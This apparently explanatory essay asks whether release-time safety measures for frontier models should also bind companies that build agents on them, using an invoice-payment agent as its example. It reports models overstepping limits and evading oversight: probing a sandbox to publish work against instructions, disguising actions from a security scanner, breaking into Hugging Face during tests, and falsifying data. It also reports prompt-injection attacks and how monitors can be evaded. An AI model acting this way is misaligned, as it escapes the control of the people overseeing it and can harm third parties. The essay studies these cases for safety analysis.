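# Should the safety measures used to release a frontier model also be required before deploying a product agent built on it?

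## What exactly is being asked, and of whom?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, tests it, adds safeguards, limits who can use it and decides whether to release it. Other companies then build products on the model. Some of these products are agents, in which the model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out, for example by sending email, changing files or making payments. The companies that build and run agents often check far less than the developer did. The question of whether agents should require the same measures is confusing because people mean different things by "the same" and have different companies in mind.

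Whether the developer's safety work is enough depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model and how much from what other companies put around it. The essay *Don’t just aim for frontier labs*, by a writer with 15 years in cybersecurity, uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that the developer has already done the work because everyone further along only sends requests to a finished model, a term that presumes the belief is false.

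### How a model becomes an agent

A model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open an inbox or move money. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the software that lets the model take actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This software, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single task can take hundreds of tool calls.

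Suppose a software company builds an agent to handle supplier invoices. It reaches the model through the developer's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's). A large retailer runs the agent on 10,000 invoices a day. The agent reads each invoice from an inbox, checks it against the retailer's ledger and prepares a payment. In the loop, the harness sends the model the text of an email, the model outputs a request to search the ledger for the order number, and the harness runs the search and returns the recorded amount. The model then outputs a request for a payment draft. The harness creates the draft unless it involves a change of bank details and the software company has written a rule that a person must approve such changes.

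Companies already sell products of this kind. *Tipalti Advances Agentic AI with New AP Agent to Bring Greater Autonomy*, a company announcement on PYMNTS, describes an agent from the payments firm Tipalti that handles invoices from capture through approval to payment and lets customers choose which steps need a human. The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* reports that BILL, a finance platform with nearly 500,000 business customers, lets them switch its AI tools off and set how much those tools do. Both accounts rest on the vendors' claims, so they show what companies sell but not how well it works.

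Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. In the invoice agent, the harness holds instructions such as "never alter a supplier's bank details", the tools are the inbox reader, the ledger search and the payment form, and the environment is the part of the retailer's network the agent can reach. Permissions determine what the agent may do with each tool. Anthropic's products let a user set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The retailer might allow every ledger search, require approval for payments above a certain sum and block edits to the supplier list.

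Sources define "harness" differently. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the harness as the layer that manages prompts, memory and the order of steps, and lists tools separately. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2026) counts the tools as part of the harness. The difference would matter for any rule about harnesses, because tools often come from yet another company. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox, which limits what a program can touch, covers only the command tool that ships with the product. Tools that a customer attaches from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

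### The four parties

Four parties are involved in the invoice agent. The last column of the table gives each party's usual name under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

| Party | What it does | In the invoice example | Usual term in the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Trains and releases the model | The company behind the API | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
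| Application builder | Adds instructions, tools and an interface | The software company | Provider of an AI system |
| Deploying organisation | Runs the product in its own work | The retailer | Deployer |
| User | Gives the agent tasks and sees the results | A clerk in the retailer's accounts department | No separate term |

The legal terms come from *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced online by the European Commission. A provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or puts it into service under its own name. The model developer and the application builder are therefore both providers, one of a model and the other of a system. A company that integrates a model into a system is called a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or someone else's. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority,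 except in personal, non-professional activity.

"AI agent" is not a legal category. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" are enough to cover agents. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On the Commission's view, the invoice agent is an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it.

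The word "deployer" has different meanings in the law and the research literature. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for the company that adapts a model to a particular use, and they point out that the Act would normally call this company a provider. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, has three main parties, the model developer, the "system deployer" and the user, and its system deployer both builds and operates the product. Keeping the builder separate from the deploying organisation is useful because they know different things. For example, the software company knows how the harness works, while the retailer knows which of its suppliers changed banks last month.

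One company can hold several of these roles. If the retailer wrote the invoice agent itself, it would be both application builder and deploying organisation. Under the Act it could be both provider and deployer, since "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. A model developer that sells its own agent, as OpenAI does with Codex, is also an application builder. Companies can also share a role. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI trained the model behind a scheduling assistant and ran the infrastructure that connected it to tools, while another firm wrote the instructions, designed the interface and supplied the email template for invitations. OpenAI now offers to do more of the builder's work. *Architecture*, a page of its developer documentation, describes an arrangement in which OpenAI runs the harness and the customer's application sends it tasks and receives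 results. If the invoice agent worked this way, the software company would not run its own product's central loop. Any duty on "application builders" would have to depend on the work each company does, since the label no longer shows which company controls which part of the agent.

Outside the four roles, Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who is affected by the AI's action but had no part in producing it. Here the recipient is the supplier waiting for its money.

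Dividing the work among so many parties makes it easy for each to blame another. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, only for the agent to buy an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The system deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have denied the agent the ability to buy things, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.

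Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the structure of the loop largely settles who is responsible. The model returns only text, and the software that receives it determines whether to act on it, so ultimate responsibility for the agent lies with its owner. Reed and colleagues disagree with placing all responsibility on one party, because developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while users know their own work but may never hear of those limitations. Burgess is right that the harness can refuse any payment the model proposes, but this helps only if a person or some piece of software can tell which payments to refuse. At one minute per invoice, checking 10,000 invoices a day by hand would take about 167 hours of work daily, or some 21 full-time clerks, and the retailer presumably bought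 the agent to avoid employing them.

### Three readings of "the same measures"

The most literal reading is repetition: the application builder must run the developer's tests again and put the same safeguards in place. Developers test, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. On this reading the software company would have to put questions about pathogens to a program that fills in payment forms. It would need specialists to write the questions and judge the answers, and the result would reveal almost nothing about whether the agent is safe to use on invoices. (It would reveal more if the agent also had an open chat window, or if the company had retrained the model.)

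Like a test, a safeguard that suits one setting can be unsuitable in another, which is a problem when every party is asked to adopt it. In October 2026, 463 experts signed an open letter to organisations "developing, deploying, and testing" models capable of cyberattacks, dpa-AFX reported in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories ask all of these organisations to start by isolating such models from outside networks. That default is workable for a laboratory experiment, but an invoice agent isolated in the same way would have no incoming email to read. The signatories do not mean the isolation to be permanent, since they also want an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting models.

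Under a second reading, adaptation, the builder would have to perform the same functions in a form that fits its product. The bioweapons test is meant to show whether the model can do serious harm before customers get it, so that the result can affect the release. For the invoice agent, the obvious counterpart is a test of whether it pays a forged invoice. This test is harder than it may sound, because a fraudulent invoice can carry the correct order reference, familiar items and a plausible amount. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* points out that it may even come from a real supplier's hijacked email account. The software company could mix forgeries like these into a batch of genuine invoices and count how many of them the agent prepares to pay. The company should also count the genuine invoices that the agent holds back. ITWeb gives the example of a supplier whose monthly bill jumps from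 about 12,000 rand to 96,000, which could be fraud or a one-off project.

The batch should also include prompt injections, which are attacks that get the agent to treat text it is reading as an instruction. For example, an invoice might say in tiny print that the finance director has already approved the new bank account. A bioweapons test would not show how the agent responds to that line.

The share of invoices that are forged is hard to estimate. In an Association for Financial Professionals survey cited by ITWeb, 76% of US organisations reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. That figure covers every kind of payments fraud and includes failed attempts, so it doesn't give a rate per invoice. But even if only one invoice in 10,000 were forged, the retailer would receive a forgery every day.

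The remaining reading is a threshold, under which the builder must take these measures only above some level of risk. A threshold determines who must act and when, but not what they must do, so it has to be combined with either repetition or adaptation. It also requires a way to assess risk. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts systems mostly by their use. The European Commission describes four levels of risk, from prohibited practices down to "minimal to no risk", where the Act imposes no obligations and companies may follow voluntary codes.

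A threshold could instead be based on permissions. Frontier Model Forum relays a rule of thumb among security practitioners that an agent is especially dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has access to the retailer's ledger and reads email that anyone can send, so it would meet all three conditions if it could also send payments or answer suppliers, but not if it only drafted payments inside the retailer's own system. Under this rule, the software company could bring its product below the threshold by removing one permission, while a rule based on the system's purpose would treat both versions alike. The permission rule seems to track the danger better here, though the safety of a drafted payment still depends on the person who approves it.

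### Law, contract or good practice

"Should be required" also leaves open who would impose the requirement. The forged-invoice test could be a legal duty that a public authority enforces against every builder in scope, whether or not the builder agrees to it. It could instead be a contractual condition, with the model developer writing the test into its API terms and cutting off customers that skip it. That condition would bind only the developer's customers, and a builder that dislikes it could look for another model.

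Contracts can also shift blame without making anything safer. Burgess observes that people who use software tools have usually agreed, often with little thought, to do so at their own risk, and that these terms transfer responsibility for safe use to them. A clause that makes the software company liable for every forged invoice gives it a reason to test, but a small company may accept the clause and still not test.

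Or the test could be good practice, which a careful builder follows because customers ask for it or because it expects trouble otherwise. Shavit and colleagues expect that the baseline practices an industry agrees on could become a foundation for the legal "standard of care", meaning what a reasonable and prudent party would do. If most builders of payment agents tested for forged invoices, a builder that had not might struggle to persuade a court that it had been careful, even if no statute required the test.

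Someone can therefore oppose ever repeating the model's release tests on an agent, consider an adapted test good practice for every agent that handles money, and want that test legally required only for agents that can pay without a person's approval.

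## What does a developer do before it releases a frontier model?

Many large developers have published a policy on how they will test new models for severe risks and how they will act on the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve promise safeguards on deployment, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and nine state when the company would call off a release.

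Developers describe what they did before a release in system cards, the reports they publish alongside a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The two system cards describe roughly the same measures. Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from the companies themselves.

| Measure | What the developer does | Failure it should catch |
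| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability evaluation | Tests whether the model can do something dangerous and compares the result with a threshold | A dangerous ability reaches customers without safeguards to match |
| Alignment evaluation | Gives the model chances to overstep its instructions or mislead its user | The model causes harm although nobody asked it to |
| Outside testing | Lets independent evaluators test the model before release | The developer's own tests have a blind spot |
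| Refusal training and classifiers | Trains the model to decline harmful requests and screens its traffic with separate programs | A customer misuses the model |
| Staged release | Gives access to a small group first | A failure that appears only in real use reaches everyone at once |
| Monitoring of use | Reviews what the model does and can stop it | Misuse or an unwanted action gets past the earlier measures |
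| Incident response | Pauses access, fixes the cause and builds new tests from it | The same failure happens again |
| Release decision | Ships, delays or withholds the model | The model goes out although the evidence is bad |

### Testing what the model can do

Capability evaluations most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model that reaches Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

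Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

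OpenAI started with a public benchmark, ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. The benchmark uses known flaws, so the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it then produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI ran all these tests with the wider access it gives to vetted defenders, because it wanted to find out what the model could do at its most dangerous.

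Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, because tests showed that the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Anthropic therefore reused the biological safeguards it had built for other models. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

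A retailer that runs an invoice agent has some reason to care about these results, because a model that can break into hardened systems would be working inside its network. It has more reason to care whether the model is inclined to attempt such attacks.

### Testing what the model tends to do

OpenAI tested Astra in a series of situations where a model might ignore a restriction. One test uses a Codex feature in which a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. The test begins just after a block. The model can stop, look for a safer method, try much the same thing again or get around the reviewer, and the last two count as failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Astra did less well with ordinary obstacles, such as a message denying access. It looked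 for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards and describes the situations as mostly low-stakes.

The test closest to the invoice agent places the model in workplace applications such as email and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user.

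| Rate of unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these scenarios difficult on purpose, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use, but they are more useful for comparison. Giving the old model a page of instructions reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing it with the new one. Such instructions are part of the harness, so whether an agent has them, and how good they are, depends on the company that builds it.

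Invented scenarios may not resemble real work, so OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Astra and Sol each write a new one, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor then graded their behaviour and flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval requirement.

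Astra had about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 invoices a day would make about six such mistakes daily. The rate may differ for invoices, though, because the simulated tasks involved code, and OpenAI considers the simulation better evidence about its own internal use than about what customers will see.

A model can also behave well because it has recognised a test. In the simulation, Astra's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had an advantage over Sol when tasks in which either model showed such signs were excluded, but a monitor can only count the suspicions that a model writes down.

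### What outside testers found

In one of OpenAI's own tests, a model faces extremely hard hacking problems and can cheat by attacking nearby infrastructure. Sol made substantial attacks in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, while Astra made none.

The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for a similar failure in a different setting and found it. It simulated a difficult cybersecurity test in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. This suggests that clearly stating what is off limits can greatly reduce such attacks. The institute does not yet know how far the result would carry over to real systems, because everything took place in simulation and Astra often considered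 that possibility in its reasoning. Even so, the result shows that OpenAI's finding of zero, which came from testing one kind of temptation, did not extend to others.

A second outside group, Apollo Research, had three days to test a near-final version. In one of its simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. At the highest effort, about half of Apollo's samples from Astra included a remark that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo thought low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic brought in METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

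### Stopping misuse

Some customers will ask for harmful things, and some will try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Developers train the model to resist them. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Separate programs called classifiers check for signs of abuse, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

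A developer can rely more on safeguards around a model than on the model's own refusals. In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in production Anthropic diverts most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and that it plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. Anthropic has also added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Testing the model alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the product, because much of the protection comes from services around the model.

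Prompt injection is a different problem because the attacker is not the customer. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an agent might read. The estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a fraudster could easily email a retailer 15 invoices with hidden attacks.

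This screening interferes with legitimate work. Anthropic has temporarily made its cyber classifiers more cautious than it would like while it tries to reduce false alarms. OpenAI warns that its system may stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the developer a chance to see how people use a model before everyone has it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers on the API to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days leaves little time to learn how the model behaves on tasks that can last for days. OpenAI made the most advanced cybersecurity abilities available more slowly, beginning with a small group of testers.

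Before releasing Astra to customers, OpenAI staged its use inside the company. Staff could not use it widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment tests and a period of restricted use. OpenAI probably learned more from this stage than from the few days between giving its first customers access and giving it to the rest, because inside the company it could watch everything the model did.

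### Monitoring the model at work

For Astra, OpenAI monitors all external use in which the model calls tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as an additional layer of protection that takes a significant amount of computing power. Classifiers read the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. A software company whose invoice agent ran on Astra would get some monitoring without building it, but would need a plan for a payment run that stops halfway.

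Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only while the reasoning is informative. Astra writes shorter and less revealing chains of thought than Sol, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model being well aligned.

The developers began by monitoring their own coding agents. OpenAI had disclosed its internal system by March 2026, when Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported on it. The published figures appear in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, which summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI:

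| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of internal coding traffic covered | About 99.9% | No figure given |
| Delay before review | About 30 minutes | After the session ends |
| Human review | No figure given | Roughly 30 summaries a week |

At both companies, the reviews in these figures took place after the agent had finished, so a warning could arrive after colleagues had accepted the agent's code. That may be tolerable for code, because a company can usually undo the change, but it would be worse for payments. An agent that handled 10,000 invoices a day, evenly around the clock, would process about 200 more in the half hour before anyone heard about the first bad one.

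Both companies now also have controls that act sooner. By September 2026, OpenAI had extended its internal monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including in training runs and tests, and the system alerted people who could stop the work. Anthropic's August report covers both the slower review and classifiers that block actions in internal use.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the company's most detailed account of its safety measures failing and of what it did next. It concerns a general-purpose model that can work on a single task for a very long time. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company and saw behaviour that its existing tests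 had not caught. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and go back to the user.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules were to submit publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off outside networks, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set a series of new records. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the company could not undo the unauthorised disclosure, which began when the model gave a document it had read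 priority over its user's instructions. A prompt injection works in much the same way, but involves an attacker.

In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the scanner would not recognise them. It openly explained its purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. Because each step could look acceptable on its own, a control that approves or blocks one action at a time had no good point at which to stop the model.

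OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, and found that a model that did better on these also behaved more safely in use. It trained the model further, after noticing that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. It built a trajectory monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. Finally, it made long sessions easier for users to inspect, so that when they receive an alert they can see what the model did and let it continue if the alarm was false.

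To test the new monitoring system, OpenAI went back to a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples of such misses:

- The model started a second agent session with fewer restrictions than the task needed.
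- It explored other machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. OpenAI gives no numbers for what the safeguards caught or missed, and the model may not have attempted the same thing on the second run, so some of the improvement could be chance. OpenAI also assessed its own misses. The third example looks minor mainly because the command failed, but the same action might succeed on a retailer's payment server. OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

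OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to combine testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause. OpenAI was unusually well placed to do this because it had trained the model, built the harness and employed the users. A company that uses a model through an API cannot retrain it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and so did an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

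The July break-in involved no customer or release. It came from the testing that is supposed to precede a release, whereas many of the measures in a developer's policy take effect when a model goes out to the public. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but was not using them where its agents were attempting the most dangerous work. Tests often run without safeguards because a developer that wants to know what a model can do, or how it behaves unaided, has to remove some of them. The test environment then has to contain the agents, which it failed to do in July.

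OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it isolated its test environments better and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. The test in which Sol attacked nearby infrastructure and Astra did not also resulted from the incident, since OpenAI built it from the hardest ExploitGym problems.

Recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity evaluations also affected other developers' risk estimates. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote of "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures, though it still puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low".

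### Deciding whether to ship

The developer uses the evidence from all these measures to decide whether to release its own product. With Astra, the measures did affect the timing. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave that finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and by 1 September it had concluded that the new protections reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

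OpenAI had a written threshold for the capability side of that decision. On alignment, its stated reason for confidence is largely that Astra respects restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a fairly modest standard, since Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. It may still be a sensible reason to release Astra, because customers would presumably keep using Sol otherwise.

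It is also unclear to outsiders who can reverse such a decision. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions for halting deployment. But the Oxford and SaferAI researchers reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made public, and they found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete but none that can withdraw it. Help Net Security notes that someone inside each company may well have that job.

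## If the model passed its tests, why might the agent still be unsafe?

A developer tests a model before knowing what other companies will connect it to. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra in workplace applications was fairly close to the work of an invoice agent, but OpenAI made up the emails, the permissions and the company. The retailer's agent works inside a real company, with real emails and permissions that OpenAI hasn't seen.

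Most obviously, the product adds permissions. If the model outputs a request to pay a supplier's new account, a test logs the request, one product drafts the payment, and another transfers the money. The product also gives the model access to private data, such as what the retailer pays each supplier, and to an inbox that anyone can write to.

Some agents keep notes between tasks, so a false note about a supplier's bank details saved in March could affect a payment in May, when the email it came from is no longer in the prompt. The agent may also deal with other agents, such as one that a supplier uses to chase late payments. Every business also has its own rules. The retailer might pay for building work only after a site manager confirms that it is finished, but no general test of the model would count paying a genuine invoice a week too early as a mistake.

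In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that most safety evaluations test the model in an isolated chat and ignore how the software around it affects the outcome. The system cards for Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do better, since many of their tests involve tools. But a model developer cannot test a combination of permissions that its customer has not chosen yet.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

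Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, the same three elements as in the Frontier Model Forum's rule of thumb. The combination is dangerous because the untrusted content can carry an attacker's instruction to send the private data to the attacker.

Suppose the software company lets the agent answer suppliers who ask when the retailer will pay them. This permission is reasonable because it saves the clerks hours, but an email with a hidden instruction could now get the agent to reply with the prices the retailer pays a competing supplier. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra show that even a much improved model sometimes follows such instructions.

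The agent needs both the ledger and the inbox to do its job, so it makes sense for the software company to restrict the reply instead. For example, the harness could send a fixed message in which the agent fills in only a payment date. The company would also have to look for less obvious ways the agent could leak information, because an agent that opens web links can pass information to whoever runs the website.

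The rule is about stolen data, but a fraudster doesn't need to steal data to get the agent to accept a forged invoice. Even an agent that only drafts payments can give a busy clerk a forged invoice with a note that everything matches. The software company would therefore also need the forged-invoice test.

### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which someone will use it. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. The paper concludes that defences against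 misuse should sit mostly outside the model, as email scanners do.

The invoice agent has the same problem with the messages it receives. A forged notice that a supplier has changed banks can match a genuine one word for word. Telling them apart requires a fact from outside the message, such as whether the supplier confirms the change when someone calls a number already on file. A more capable model cannot find that fact in the text, but the product can require the phone call before payment.

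Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title. They are writing mainly about misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Even for misuse, they make an exception for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, where it is important for the model itself to refuse because the material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

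Their essay is most out of date on biological weapons. They argued that the information is readily available online and that the hard part is the laboratory work. That may have fairly described what models added in 2024, but Anthropic now treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. A model with that ability has it in every product where users can ask what they like. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls such concerns "upstream", along with a model's ability to evade human control. It contrasts them with "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, such as the road layout and speed limits that a self-driving car will meet.

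It is less clear how much a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to respect a limit that is in its way, depend on the model and how much on its context. In 2026, several groups of researchers tried both moving a model to another harness and replacing the model while keeping the context the same. The first change would make no difference if the tendencies belonged entirely to the model, and the second would make no difference if they belonged entirely to the context.

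### One model in several harnesses

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in up to five coding-agent harnesses. Each of its 212 tasks contains a trap, such as third-party code that steals passwords when the agent installs it. Programs then check what happened, for example whether the task's fake passwords reached a server.

An agent can avoid harm because it is too incompetent to finish a task, so the researchers paired every task with a harmless version. They ran both versions four times and scored an agent only on tasks whose harmless version it completed every time. An agent failed a task if even one of its four runs was harmful, which makes the failure rates higher than they would be for a single attempt.

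Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It passed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both harnesses, so a difference in competence does not explain the gap. Anyone who had tested the model only in Mini-SWE-agent would have badly underestimated how often it causes harm in Codex.

Feng and colleagues think that failures in Codex are partly due to its instruction to keep going until the problem is completely solved. Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi K3 to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and that it ought to pause. It then wrote that the harness's instructions left no room to stop and ask, and it published the files. In another run with the same instructions,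 Kimi K3 stopped. The first run shows how a harness can override a model's caution, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happened to GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 is also an outlier. For each of the other ten models, the failure rates in its best and worst harnesses differed by 6 to 15 percentage points. Failure rates varied far more between models. In Mini-SWE-agent alone, they ranged from 19.8% for Qwen3.8-Max to 97.7% for the small Qwen3.5-4B. In this benchmark, choosing a safer model would usually have helped a builder much more than choosing a safer harness. These results count against the view that safety isn't a property of the model at all.

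However, the experiment probably understates how much safer a harness can make a model. Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the approvals and sandbox in Codex to see what the agents would do without human intervention. Those controls are some of a harness's main safeguards.

Two other benchmarks found larger effects. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 128 legitimate jobs, each involving a document, message or other item that contained a malicious instruction. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that take effect later, through something the harness has stored. The table shows some results for one model in two harnesses.

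| Model | Study | Measure | Safer harness | Less safe harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | Feng and colleagues | Tasks with harm | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Feng and colleagues | Tasks with harm | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| GLM-5.2 | Bai and colleagues | Successful attacks | 12.6% (Nanobot) | 54.7% (OpenClaw) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Bai and colleagues | Successful attacks | 37.3% (Nanobot) | 65.4% (Hermes) |
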